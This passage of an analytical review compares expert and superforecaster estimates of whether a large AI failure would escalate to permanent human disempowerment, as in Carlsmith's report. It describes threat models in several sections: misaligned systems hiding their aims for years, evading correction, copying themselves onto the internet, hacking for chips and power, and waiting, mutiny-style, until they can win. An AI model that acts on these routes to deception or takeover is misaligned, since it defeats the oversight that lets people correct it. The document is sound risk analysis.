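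Carlsmith replied that the garage scenario was a straw man. He also used his comparison to chimpanzees to argue that many competing systems could disempower people as surely as a single dominant one. Competition among AI systems therefore does not reassure him unless humans are serious competitors too.

Carlsmith saw two ways people might be able to resist misaligned APS systems. They might learn to build aligned APS systems that can resist the misaligned ones, or they might fail at that but have enough other advantages, such as simpler AI tools, good computer security, control over chips, existing armies, and misaligned systems that they can still get useful work out of. Carlsmith thought aligned systems would be a real solution, but the other advantages looked to him like "a temporary fix if it works at all", because the most advanced systems would keep improving. Step 5 assumes that step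 3 has come true and aligned systems are much harder to build, so the reviewers had to think mostly about the temporary fix. Carlsmith guessed that he and Aschenbrenner disagreed mainly about how much it would help.

He also thought it plausible that one company, country or AI system would pull far enough ahead to dominate everyone else, which Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage". He granted that anyone who believes this has to explain why nobody has taken over the world yet. In response, he suggested that technology would be more powerful and change faster than in the past, and that power has tended to become more centralized over time.

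#### Defensive AI

Aschenbrenner expected other AI systems to supply plenty of "firepower" for the human side. He thought hacking would be central to how an APS system gained control of infrastructure and armies, and he expected very advanced narrow programs to defend against it. He thought that aligning an AI might be hard, but that telling one system to fight another would not be, whether to counter disinformation or to hold off an enemy's robot army. He imagined a frightening incident that people contained, followed by a moratorium on such systems while narrower AI helped researchers work out how to align them.

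Carlsmith questioned nearly every part of this. He argued that attackers might keep their advantage over defenders in computer security, and that a system can also gain power by persuading, threatening or trading with people. A misaligned system that people order into a fight will still seize power for itself given a good enough chance. To have it fight for them without seizing power, they would have to control its opportunities and incentives, which is much the same problem as making it safe to begin with. They would also want it to win, and would be tempted to give it more resources and freedom to act.

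He hoped that earlier, less dangerous systems would help solve alignment, and called this one of the main ways things could go well. He thought the moratorium would be harder to achieve. An incident would have to be scary enough for governments everywhere to halt a profitable industry that also brought them power, yet the system behind it would have to be too weak to succeed. He thought the range of ability that met both conditions might be narrow.

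He conceded that much would change if he was wrong to assume that planning and an understanding of power make a system better than narrow tools at science, strategy and persuasion. If they don't, narrow defensive tools could match the misaligned systems, and there would be less reason to build APS systems, which would lower the probability of step 2 as well.

#### Computing power

Aschenbrenner argued that governments could use ordinary force against a rogue system, because advanced AI runs on large numbers of specialized chips. The US Navy could stop chip shipments, and Tomahawk missiles could destroy data centers. He asked why people would ever let a misaligned system get hold of a large share of the world's computing power.

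Carlsmith agreed that AI is easier to track when it needs a lot of computing power, but he pointed out that training a system takes far more computing than running it, so an existing system might be dangerous without a large share of the world's chips. It would not need most of them to build biological weapons, for instance. The system could also hide its equipment, improve its software to get more out of that equipment, or buy, hack or talk its way into more. The missile strike would also require somebody to know which building to hit and be sure enough to order the attack. Carlsmith thought the dangerous activity might be going on inside a company or a government, where interfering would have serious political or military consequences, and there might be too many such projects to stop them all.

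#### Deception and correlated failure

Aschenbrenner thought the strongest counterargument was deception. People might give more and more control to systems that seemed harmless, then find out ten years later that the systems had been fooling them all along. He considered this implausible because a single AI would have to seem harmless throughout testing and years of use, and rival powers would have to adopt it too, since any large army outside its control could resist. Many different systems would all have to be misaligned in the same way and keep up the pretense together from the start, with many chances for one of them to slip up or defect. He also thought it would take an extreme failure for American and Chinese military AI systems, built to fight each other, to cooperate.

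Carlsmith answered by separating misalignment, deception and collaboration. He thought misalignment could easily be correlated, because it depends on whether anybody has worked out how to align APS systems. If nobody has, everybody who builds one will build a misaligned one, including both sides in an arms race. He also expected a lot of deception, since hiding its aims is useful to any system that seeks power over the long run, but he did not expect the systems to plan it together or assume that they would collaborate. In a slower and more competitive world, he expected complicated bargaining between people and moderately powerful AI systems, with no single "AI bloc", and he found that somewhat comforting. One system might expose another's deception if people could give it a reason to.

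He also doubted that people would undo every seizure of power short of a complete takeover. If a system copied itself onto the internet and quietly made money there, or got a corporation to act on its behalf, it might become one more problem the world lives with. Many such problems can accumulate without any dramatic betrayal.

#### Caution about new technology

Aschenbrenner's last argument was that societies are, if anything, too cautious about new technology. Regulators paused a Covid vaccine over very rare side effects while a new variant was spreading. No country ran trials in 2020 that deliberately infected volunteers, although he thought such trials could have brought vaccines forward by six months or more and given the country that ran them a huge advantage. Competitive pressure did not make anyone reckless in the pandemic, and he saw no reason why it would with AI. Carlsmith agreed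 that this helped somewhat, but he pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, as a counterexample.

The vaccine cases support Aschenbrenner's view that people shut things down quickly when harm is visible. They are weaker evidence about step 5, which applies only if caution has already failed once.

#### What his 20 percent includes

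Aschenbrenner's figure and Carlsmith's 40 percent don't measure quite the same thing. Aschenbrenner said he was mostly counting catastrophic disempowerment and leaving out cases where a "subtly misaligned" system took over. He thought people would fight hard against an AI with terrible objectives and would probably win, so the systems they failed to stop would tend to be ones that did not alarm them much. His example was an AI that maximized GDP, properly understood, and perhaps neglected opera. He thought most AI takeovers would be more like the victory of a political party one dislikes than like a Nazi conquest.

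The question covered disempowerment of every kind, so his answer should have been higher than 20 percent. Taken literally, his remarks put it above 40 percent, because all takeovers must account for more than that if catastrophic ones account for about 20 percent and are the minority. He may not have meant to be so exact, but the gap between him and Carlsmith on escalation is smaller than it looks from their published numbers, and may not exist. Part of their disagreement is about how bad a takeover would be. Carlsmith thought that in most cases people would badly want to stop it and be unable to, and that an AI maximizing GDP would soon break the connection between GDP and human welfare.

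Aschenbrenner gave step 6 only 50 percent, partly because he could not tell whether an AI's values would be worse than ours. He argued that evolution, though a crude process, still produced a sophisticated morality. His figures for steps 5 and 6 lower Carlsmith's total from 5 percent to about 1.3 percent, and his lower estimate for step 1 reduces it further, to 0.5 percent.

The two reviewers left open how long people without aligned APS systems could keep up with misaligned ones. Their comparisons don't settle the question, because China and Amazon are made up of people, who depend on the cooperation of other people, and chimpanzees never had tools that could guard a network or do research for them. Aschenbrenner wanted technical work on whether AI systems could sustain correlated deception for years and whether AI might improve itself very suddenly. He said the results could substantially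 change his estimate.

### Garfinkel's trouble picturing the outcome

Ben Garfinkel, the reviewer whose total came to 0.4 percent and who would have preferred to skip step 4, gave escalation 30 percent. Yet in his answers to Open Philanthropy he called Carlsmith's discussion of correction "reasonably persuasive". He did not explain the 30 percent, but he said that his trouble picturing the outcome made it hard to put a probability on the report's central claim.

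He asked whether disempowerment might happen piece by piece, with different groups of AI systems each removing a "unit" of human agency in successive years, or through a single disaster that tips the balance. He thought the answer mattered for whether people could correct course. Carlsmith replied that he was more hopeful about the slow version, because people might notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. Carlsmith gave most weight to two other possibilities. In one, some AI systems gain nearly all power through a decisive strategic advantage. In the other, misaligned systems around the world gain power in different ways within a fairly short time, perhaps less than five years, without any coordinated rebellion. Carlsmith's 40 percent estimate does not depend on a sudden take-off, but much of it evidently comes from futures in which governments have only a few years to react.

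Garfinkel, too, was unsure what counts as disempowerment. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagined a world run by emulations of human brains, and Garfinkel could see a case both for and against calling humanity disempowered there. Carlsmith said it would depend on whether the emulations count as human, which he tends to think they do, and on how far people had intended the change.

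Garfinkel also distinguished a single AI system from a large collection of simpler ones, such as a fully automated corporation. He was more optimistic about a world where power-seeking comes only from interactions among many systems, because measures such as keeping humans involved at certain points seem much more promising there. Carlsmith agreed. Neither gave separate probabilities for the two kinds of world.

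Garfinkel disagreed with the report mainly over step 3, to which he gave only 15 percent. He wrote that it would be easy to make exploding pants by putting gunpowder in the pockets, but that no normal way of making pants produces explosions. He thought it was an open question whether an AI that kills everyone is more like exploding pants or more like a crashing plane. Using Carlsmith's figure for step 5 would have raised his total from 0.4 to about 0.5 percent, and using Carlsmith's figure for step 3 instead would have raised it to 1.1 percent.

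### Levinstein and Tarsney

Levinstein and Christian Tarsney each gave escalation a 50 percent chance, higher than Carlsmith did. Levinstein was also more pessimistic about step 4, so his combined figure was 40 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 26. Tarsney thought the trillion-dollar failure was less likely than Carlsmith did, so his combined figure was 20 percent.

Levinstein wanted Carlsmith to pay more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI systems, and to advantages other than intelligence that humans might have. These points are close to Aschenbrenner's concerns and tend to make escalation less likely. Levinstein also raised the possibility that people would hand power to AI systems voluntarily, which would make correction harder because people are less likely to resist a change they chose. Finally, he argued that humans, the most intelligent agents anybody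 has observed, are not especially power-seeking. That bears mostly on whether AI systems would seek power at all, and step 5 assumes they do.

Tarsney's distinctive objection concerned the value of the outcome. He thought it plausible that in the worlds where AI systems disempower humanity, people should have given those systems power but refused. Garfinkel similarly suggested that people might enslave AI systems or create ones that suffer, in which case accidentally losing control could be morally better than keeping it. This argument lowers the probability of step 6, which Tarsney put at 80 percent, but doesn't change the probability of escalation.

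### The two figures below 1 percent

David Thorstad put the chance of escalation, step 5, at 0.5%. He doubted that the AI systems' hold on power would be permanent. Step 5 requires them to take power and keep it indefinitely, which is a much stronger claim than a temporary loss of control. It would be false if people regained power after twenty years.

This is a good reason for a lower figure than Carlsmith's, but an estimate of half a percent requires great confidence. It means that if misaligned AI did a trillion dollars of damage in each of two hundred worlds, people would keep or regain control in all but one. Extinction is permanent without any further effort by the AI, so the estimate also requires extinction to be very unlikely even after such a disaster. Systems that had taken power in pursuit of long-term goals would also have strong reason to stop people from taking it back.

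Thorstad's total for the whole chain was 0.00002 percent, or about one in five million. One commenter on the reviews found this laughable. Another replied that extreme probabilities are not wrong in principle, because a person who spreads belief over millions of possibilities must consider most of them very unlikely. Thorstad's 0.1 percent for step 3 lowers his total more than his figure for step 5 does. Replacing the step 5 figure with Carlsmith's 40 percent would multiply the total by 80 but leave it below one in fifty thousand. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad later disputed an earlier part of the argument, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek power.

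The second anonymous reviewer, an academic computer scientist, put the chance of escalation far below 1 percent but the chance of step 4 above 80 percent. This reviewer thought that warning shots and corrections might come from people misusing AI. Presumably, a world that had already defended itself against criminals with powerful AI would be better prepared for AI that misbehaved on its own. The reviewer also complained that the report neglected possible connections between catastrophes caused by misuse and by misalignment.

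It is doubtful whether this figure answers the question. The same reviewer gave step 6 much less than 0.1 percent, which Carlsmith's summary of the reviews marks as a possible misreading. Taken at face value, the step 6 figure means that it would almost certainly not be a catastrophe if AI systems permanently disempowered nearly everyone. More likely, the reviewer was estimating the chance of the whole sequence, without assuming the earlier steps. If the reviewer estimated step 5 the same way, the conditional probability could be much higher. Leaving this reviewer out would raise the median on step 5 from 50 to 57 percent, and counting Soares as well would raise it to 64.

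## Reviewers who put the chance above half

The other six reviewers thought escalation more likely than not. Carlsmith's summary of the reviews lists a single figure from Soares for the last three steps together, but Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* also gives off-the-cuff estimates for all six steps, including 95 percent each for steps 4 and 5.

These six differed widely on the overall risk. The last two columns of the table come from multiplying each person's own figures. Wallace gave no figure for step 6, so his calculation stops at disempowerment.

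| Reviewer | Step 5: escalation | Step 1: APS systems by 2070 | Whole chain | Whole chain if APS systems arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | 64% | 65% | 9% | 14% |
| Wallace | 75% | 10% | 2% | 17% |
| Lifland | 80% | 65% | 30% | 46% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 90% | 2% | 3% |
| Kokotajlo | 95% | 77% | 44% | 57% |
| Soares | 95% | 85% | 69% | 81% |
| *Carlsmith, for comparison* | 40% | 65% | 5% | 8% |

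Kokotajlo and Soares both thought that multiplying gave too low a total, and Kokotajlo's own overall figure was 65 percent.

### How a high figure can go with a low risk

The software engineer put the chance of escalation at 90 percent but reached a lower total than Carlsmith, because this reviewer gave step 4 only 10 percent, which makes the two steps combined 9 percent. The engineer expected warning shots and ordinary feedback to stop misaligned systems long before they did a trillion dollars of damage. The engineer also thought developers might be unable to make their systems more capable without first gaining better control over how those systems make decisions. This reviewer found Carlsmith's comparison with climate change misleading, because far more people and companies can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems.

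All of these are reasons to think step 4 won't happen. If it happened anyway, most of them would have turned out to be wrong, and little would be left to stop the damage from growing. That is probably why the same person was so pessimistic about step 5.

As an invented example of this effect, suppose that one possible world in ten is careless. A trillion-dollar failure has a 90 percent chance there, and 99 percent of such failures escalate. In the nine careful worlds, the chance of a failure is only 1 percent, and people reverse four out of five. The overall chance of a trillion-dollar failure is then about 10 percent. But nine-tenths of those failures happen in the careless world, so the chance that a failure escalates is about 92 percent. Someone who believed this would be optimistic about nine worlds in ten but would still have to give step 5 a higher figure than Lifland did. Similarly,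 someone who becomes surer that ordinary safeguards work should lower step 4 and may have to raise step 5.

Wallace's total is low for a different reason. He gave APS systems a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2070. He suspected that understanding an AI's goals is closely connected with understanding how to build an APS system, and he doubted that people would teach such systems their goals through anything as crude as training data, so he gave step 3 only 30 percent. But he put step 4 at 95 percent and step 5 at 75 percent. His main objections concern the early steps, and they may explain why the later figures are high, because people who built APS systems without understanding their goals would be in the situation he thought a competent field would avoid.

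Wallace therefore gives a higher chance of disempowerment than Carlsmith does in a world that has APS systems, 17 percent against 8, although his total is less than half of Carlsmith's. News that the technology was coming sooner than he expected should raise his total a great deal, from about 2 percent to 17 if he became certain of step 1 and changed nothing else. The engineer's total would hardly change, because the engineer already thought the systems were very likely to arrive.

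### Biased decisions and many actors

Nanda thought that Carlsmith's discussion of deployment relied too heavily on rational agents weighing costs and benefits, and paid too little attention to bias. Bias also matters at step 5, because the people deciding whether to shut a system down after a disaster may have profited from it or vouched for it. He also wanted warning shots to be a separate variable. His 64 percent could, for instance, be an average of 90 percent for disasters that come without warning and 50 percent for those that follow one, if he expected a warning about two-thirds of the time. Nobody can tell from the single figure whether he thought warnings matter a lot or hardly at all.

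Lifland objected that Carlsmith's steps cover only whether a catastrophe happens, so readers tend to imagine one system, or one set of systems, and ask whether it would take over. Good players of strategy board games, he wrote, think about "win conditions", the positions from which they would be fairly confident of winning. He thought readers should likewise ask how people could reach a state in which no actor anywhere deploys a system that disempowers humanity. If that state is hard to reach, very high probabilities are reasonable, though they feel overconfident to anyone picturing a single system.

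His view is arithmetically plausible as long as the danger keeps coming back. Suppose people contain the trillion-dollar disaster, but each year afterwards there is a 5 percent chance that somebody deploys a system that disempowers humanity. The chance of getting through twenty such years is 36 percent. At 10 percent a year it is 12 percent. Carlsmith's figure implies a 60 percent chance of avoiding escalation, which requires the yearly risk to be below 5 percent or to fall quickly. Lifland suggested it might fall if, for example, the main developers agree to slow down, safe AI systems that are not APS systems watch for dangerous ones, and researchers use the safe systems, or emulations of human brains, to make progress on alignment.

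Carlsmith replied that the chance of reaching a nearly optimal future was too broad a subject because it would include people misusing aligned AI, mediocre outcomes and disasters unrelated to AI. He granted that his report could have said more clearly that humanity needs to reach a state in which nobody deploys misaligned, power-seeking systems. Lifland accepted that his framing might make the project harder and that risks unrelated to AI were outside its scope, but he still thought that even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes needs to know which states are stable enough to avoid them.

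### Soares's narrow band

Soares gave two reasons for thinking that a misaligned system in use would end in catastrophe. He thought that few disasters would be large enough to count and small enough to reverse, and that people would respond badly even to one of those. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. What a system can do depends on the quality of its thinking, and a small gain in quality can bring a sudden gain in ability.
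2. The technologies that would let a system defeat humanity are limited mainly by thinking, and not by factories or money.
3. AI systems will therefore pass quickly through the range of ability in which they could do a trillion dollars of damage but could not kill everyone.
4. So trillion-dollar disasters that people survive will be rare.
5. If one did occur, people would waste the warning.

To illustrate the sudden gains, Soares said he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours by six-year-olds. His example of a technology limited by thinking was tiny machines built from proteins. Cells already contain ribosomes, which assemble proteins to order, so he thought a mind that understood protein folding well enough could design such machines and hire people over the internet to do the physical work. The machines could spread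 unnoticed into every human bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. A system that completed 90 percent of the design would not get machines with 90 percent of the effect.

Carlsmith was unsure that the band was so narrow. Aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet in 1903 and took years to reach the 1,600 miles or so needed to cross the Atlantic. Word processors have also improved version by version. Someone who could almost build such machines might be able to do a good deal with what they had. Soares agreed that a nearly finished design would be useful, but said that it would not let anyone come close to saving the world. Carlsmith found the comparison with six-year-olds more convincing, and thought it plausible that an AI model ten times larger than its predecessor would think much better. A commenter used the same comparison to argue the opposite, since 200,000 hours are enough to raise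 a six-year-old and train her as an engineer, leaving 800,000 hours for engineering, and the narrow band rules out such slow improvement.

Whether takeover depends mainly on thinking is also uncertain. Carlsmith said it is harder to describe how one system could defeat everybody without nanoscale machines, engineered diseases and nearly unlimited hacking. Persuasion, economic output and seizing ordinary weapons seemed to him harder routes to takeover. Soares thought that unlimited hacking, biotechnology, direct manipulation of human minds and unknown physics were more than enough, and that the case was close to settled. Few readers will find it settled, since nobody has built the nanoscale machines and the physics is unknown.

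Even so, Carlsmith wrote that he was sympathetic to points like the one about the narrow band, and that he had been thinking of revising his step 5 figure to allow for a closer connection between a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment.

Soares and Carlsmith were also estimating different things. Soares wrote that he was using his own notion of systems worth worrying about, ones whose long chains of reasoning give them access to what he called "the Scary Stuff". Carlsmith's APS systems include much weaker ones. Soares acknowledged that this might account for some of the disagreement. The band would have looked wider to him if he had pictured the weaker systems.

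### If the damage rises gradually

The trillion dollars in step 4 is a total, so five hundred incidents of $2 billion each would reach it without any one system coming close to being able to take over. Soares's claim about sudden gains applies to what a single system can do, so it can't rule out a disaster that builds up this way.

His defense has to be that there won't be time. He said that whether what he called the endgame lasted three months or three years mattered much less than how well people had prepared before it began. Three months would hardly be long enough for five hundred incidents and a response to each. Carlsmith expected years of work with systems capable enough to provide real evidence about the problem. He also objected to the image of "a big red deploy button" that people press once with their fingers crossed. He thought developers would deploy systems in limited settings,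 learn from what went wrong and reduce the systems' influence when they saw trouble.

A formula separates Soares's two reasons. Let *x* be the share of trillion-dollar disasters that are beyond reversal from the start, and let *r* be the chance that people fail to correct the others. Then

chance of escalation = *x* + (1 − *x*) × *r*

If half of the disasters are irreversible and people fail in nine out of ten of the rest, the chance of disempowerment is 95 percent, Soares's figure. If the damage mostly rises gradually, so that only a tenth of the disasters are irreversible, the chance is still 91 percent. To bring it down to Carlsmith's 40 percent, the chance that people fail would then have to fall to one in three. Gradual damage therefore does little to rebut Soares unless people use the time it gives them, so his estimate depends mostly on his view of institutions.

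### The response to a clear warning

Soares cited the coronavirus as evidence about institutions, calling it a 10-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics. He bet that the world would not respond by stopping gain-of-function research, or by building and maintaining the means to develop and distribute vaccines quickly. He wrote that gain-of-function research had dubious benefits, huge risks and only a handful of academics to defend it, whereas AI would have large, visible benefits and enormous business interests behind it. He also expected people to explain away an AI disaster by saying that the system had erred only because it was too stupid.

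Carlsmith found the gain-of-function example fairly compelling, but he contrasted it with the reactions to the much smaller disasters at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He added that some of what people call incompetence could help, such as instinctive suspicion of new technology, heavy regulation and the backlash against small accidents with self-driving cars.

Carlsmith then described a case in which an AI system crashes the financial system and tries to kill everybody with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people, and the world stops it only by turning off the entire internet and destroying large numbers of computers. Carlsmith did not expect people to ignore this and build a smarter version. He could readily imagine bans on research, and governments threatening to bomb any country that built a big enough computing cluster. Soares agreed that this scenario might be enough to change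 people's minds, but predicted that it wouldn't happen, because it required a system in too narrow a range of ability.

Soares is pessimistic about how institutions would respond to disasters that people can argue about, but he largely gave up that pessimism for a disaster that they could not. His high figure therefore depends on the narrow band for the worst recoverable disasters and on the coronavirus comparison for the milder ones. That comparison is loose. Nobody established that gain-of-function research had caused the pandemic, so many people saw no reason to ban it, whereas the source of an AI disaster might be much plainer. But if the damage came from five hundred separate $2 billion incidents, people could easily blame a different company for each one.

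People could know which system was responsible and still not know how to fix it. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies the book Soares later wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, answers "Maybe" and urges people to prepare in advance. It gives the example of the Apollo 1 fire, which killed the crew. NASA's engineers were close enough to a working rocket to find out exactly what had gone wrong, and six of the seven craft they later sent to land on the moon did so. The page contrasts this with AI systems that behave in ways nobody predicted.

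### Kokotajlo on the warnings that might not come

Kokotajlo thought that much of the optimism about AI comes down to warning shots, or goes together with a belief in them. His case, as Carlsmith summarized it, has three premises:

1. People who expect things to go well are mostly expecting early, containable failures that alert everybody.
2. There are many ways for suitable warnings not to arrive.
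3. Civilization would probably not respond adequately anyway.

The first premise fits the software engineer well, who relied on warning shots and feedback. It fits Aschenbrenner only in part, because he pictured a frightening incident followed by a moratorium, but much of his case rested on rival powers and control over chips, which would still be there if no warning came. It fits Thorstad badly, because he doubted that any takeover would be permanent.

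The second premise doesn't require a sudden jump in what AI can do, because ability can grow gradually without a gradual rise in damage. A participant in an online debate about warning shots gave the example of a ship's crew turning against its captain. Morale and the captain's popularity fall a little every week, but the sailors are clever enough to say nothing until enough of them are ready and each knows that the others are. The captain sees an obedient crew until the day of the mutiny, though nothing about the crew changed suddenly.

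If the damage rises gradually, this premise fails, because each incident is a warning. But some systems might hide their misalignment while others make obvious mistakes. People would learn a lot about the systems that made mistakes, and might wrongly conclude that the others were safe.

The argument also applies more directly to step 4 than to step 5. By step 5, a trillion dollars of damage has already happened, which is a kind of warning even if none came before it. The mutiny shows how Kokotajlo's 95 percent could still make sense. Sailors who are careful enough to wait will not start a fight they expect to lose. If careful systems cause most of the damage, that is a sign that they think they can win, and the damage may be the start of the takeover itself. Damage from impatient or short-sighted systems is weak evidence of who would win. The chance of disempowerment at step 5 therefore depends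 heavily on which sort of system does the damage, and with many different developers it would probably be both.

Warning shots also help only if people can respond to them effectively. In another online discussion, a forecaster whose view of take-off was close to Kokotajlo's gave a 75 percent chance to at least one warning shot, but listed three other things that had to go right. People worried about AI would need a plan for reacting to it and enough influence to carry the plan out, and the plan would have to be good enough to change the outcome. If each of these had a 70 percent chance given the ones before, a warning shot that did occur would change the outcome about 34 percent of the time. Allowing for the chance that none occurs lowers this to about 26 percent.

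Time affects all of these conditions, and Kokotajlo expected little time before APS systems arrived. His median date for them was 2030, while Carlsmith gave a 20 percent chance that they would arrive by then. In the discussion under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the two found that they agreed on more than they had thought, but this gap remained. Kokotajlo thought it made little practical difference. Carlsmith thought it might matter, especially to someone who believes the risk is higher if the systems come soon. Soares does believe that, and said he would give much better odds if they arrived after 2070. Step 5 therefore depends partly on dates, and a person who doubts the short timelines has some reason to doubt the 95 percent.

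Kokotajlo also argued for at least a minimal deference to pessimists. Carlsmith had suggested to Soares a similar approach, which was to take the chance that human-level AI arrives by 2070 and then ask how likely it is that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about what follows. If we apply this rule to step 5, anybody who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the right figure is 95 percent can't consistently go below about 24 percent, which is more than Aschenbrenner gave. The rule also constrains high estimates. To stay at 95 percent, Kokotajlo can give Aschenbrenner's 20 percent a weight of no more than about 6 percent, even if he regards disempowerment as certain otherwise.

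## The superforecasters' estimate of 5 percent

Open Philanthropy chose Carlsmith's earlier reviewers largely for their ideas about AI, but in 2022 a second project put nearly the same questions to people chosen for their forecasting records. Good Judgment Inc., which sells forecasts by superforecasters, collected individual reviews from 21 of them, ten classed as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. The final median for step 5 was 5 percent, an eighth of Carlsmith's figure and a tenth of the earlier reviewers' median.

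The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund set up by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding under a $231,000 contract. Open Philanthropy was Carlsmith's employer, so it was paying for the review of his report, though the result was not favorable to the report.

The forecasters gave a probability for each of the argument's six steps and for all six together. They also answered a question about whether splitting the argument into steps had distorted their estimates. Finally, they estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would arrive, and how likely losing control of it was to ruin humanity's future.

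In September 2022 each forecaster worked alone. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge each other and revise their answers, and other superforecasters added theirs. It reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest answers. Carlsmith (2023) published both sets of results that October in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

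| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | First round, 2022 | Final round, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failure | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Escalation | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Whole chain, estimated directly | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

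Between the two rounds, the medians rose for the first three steps and fell for the last three. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in those months, which may be why the forecasters became more confident that APS systems would arrive. The direct estimate for the whole chain also rose, and it is about five times the product of the final medians.

The median estimate for step 5 fell from 13.5 to 5 percent, but it is hard to know why. If forecasters had only moved toward the middle of the group, the median would have stayed about the same. So either the discussion persuaded many of them to lower their estimates, or the forecasters who joined later were more optimistic. Carlsmith published individual answers only for the first round, so readers can't check which it was.

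### Agreement up to the disaster

The superforecasters' final medians for steps 1 to 3 multiply to 42 percent, twice Carlsmith's 21 percent. Their figure for step 4 is lower than his, so they give a similar chance of a trillion-dollar failure by 2070, about 10 percent compared with his 13.5 percent. They differ mainly on whether such a failure would go on to disempower humanity. Their medians imply a chance of disempowerment of about 0.5 percent, compared with 5.4 percent from his figures.

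The superforecasters' estimates for steps 4 and 5 multiply to 1.25 percent (0.25 × 0.05), about a twentieth of Carlsmith's 26 percent. Their estimate is lower than his by a factor of 2.6 for step 4 and by a factor of 8 for step 5. On their figures, the chance that humanity loses control if somebody deploys a misaligned system is between 1.25 and 5 percent, compared with 26 to 40 percent on Carlsmith's.

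Historical base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before, can easily lead to an estimate of about 5 percent. A critic who had discussed AI with a few superforecasters reported that they mostly argued from base rates and pointed out that new technologies have rarely threatened humanity's survival. For step 5, the relevant record is that of very costly disasters. Someone might count twenty wars, pandemics and financial crashes that each cost more than a trillion dollars, none of which ended with humanity permanently losing control. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating the chance of something that has never happened, adds one to the number of occurrences and two to the number of trials, which gives 1 in 22, or about 4.5 percent.

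The count of twenty is invented, and a different count would change the answer. The larger problem is that an AI disaster may not belong on the list. The same critic thought that advanced AI is less like another technology than like a new species cleverer than ours. Carlsmith's chimpanzee example supports a similar point, since a chimpanzee looking back over its species' past disasters would have found that chimpanzees recovered from all of them. But anyone who rejects the historical record needs some other reason for choosing 40 percent over 5.

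### The first-round answers

The forecasters gave the answers below before they had talked to each other, so these are the best evidence of what they thought separately. The table is sorted by the answer to step 5, from lowest to highest. The combined step is the product of each person's answers to steps 4 and 5.

| Forecaster | Step 4 | Step 5 | Combined step | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 2 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
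| Expert 1 | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 8 | 5% | below 0.5% | below 0.03% | below 0.5%, or 5% |
| Non-expert 10 | 3% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 20% |
| Expert 8 | 0.001% | 1% | 0.00001% | 50% |
| Non-expert 9 | 15% | 1% | 0.2% | 75% |
| Non-expert 3 | 60% | 1% | 0.6% | 95% |
| Non-expert 5 | 40% | 4% | 1.6% | 100% |
| Expert 4 | 7% | 5% | 0.4% | 6% |
| Non-expert 11 | 50% | 10% | 5% | 99% |
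| Expert 5 | 80% | 12% | 9.6% | 20% |
| Expert 9 | 40% | 15% | 6% | 10% |
| Non-expert 7 | 35% | 20% | 7% | 99% |
| Non-expert 1 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 98% |
| Non-expert 6 | 100% | 20% | 20% | 99% |
| Expert 10 | 0.05% | 29% | 0.02% | 78% |
| Non-expert 4 | 60% | 30% | 18% | 50% |
| Expert 7 | 20% | 33% | 6.6% | 20% |
| Non-expert 2 | 25% | 40% | 10% | 95% |
| Expert 6 | 2% | 50% | 1% | 95% |
| Expert 3 | 30% | 70% | 21% | 98% |

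Carlsmith adjusted two of the rows. Expert 10 had answered every question twice, using two definitions of strategic awareness, so Carlsmith averaged the answers. Good Judgment's original data gave 0.01 percent for several of Non-expert 8's answers, and Carlsmith replaced these with what he took to be the answers in the written review.

No forecaster's estimate for the two steps combined reached Carlsmith's 26 percent. Expert 3 came closest, with 21. The median is 1.6 percent, not far above the 1.25 percent from the final round, so the forecasters were already very optimistic before anyone could influence them. The average is 5.6 percent, because a handful of people gave answers between 10 and 21. A decision-maker who thought the more worried forecasters might well be right would care about the average, because the median doesn't reflect how high their answers were.

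Seven forecasters put the chance of a trillion-dollar failure at 40 percent or more but the chance of escalation at 20 percent or less. Non-expert 6 was certain of the failure, and Expert 5 put it at 80 percent. The seven evidently expected AI systems to do great harm and people to stop them, as Aschenbrenner did. Non-expert 3 held this view most strongly, giving the failure 60 percent and escalation 1 percent, an estimate nearly as low as Thorstad's.

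Others expected people to prevent the disaster. Expert 8 was certain of steps 2 and 3 but put the chance of a trillion-dollar failure in that world at one in 100,000. The chance could be that low only if nearly every company and government chose not to deploy the unsafe systems, or if the deployed systems hardly ever had an opportunity to do much damage before 2070. The incentives to deploy make the first unlikely, and it is hard to see how anyone could be so sure of the second.

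Expert 6 put step 4 at only 2 percent but step 5 at 50 percent, much like the software engineer among the earlier reviewers. Expert 6 also thought there was only a 9 percent chance of APS systems by 2070. Non-expert 2, who gave escalation 40 percent, put that chance at 5 percent. Both doubted that APS systems would come soon but still took seriously what could happen if they did.

Good Judgment published 17 of the 21 reviews. The other four forecasters, all experts, kept theirs private. They include Expert 8 as well as Experts 3 and 6, who gave the highest answers to step 5 and were the only forecasters more pessimistic about escalation than Carlsmith. The highest answer to step 5 with a public explanation is Non-expert 2's 40 percent. The published reviews therefore represent the optimistic side much better than the pessimistic side.

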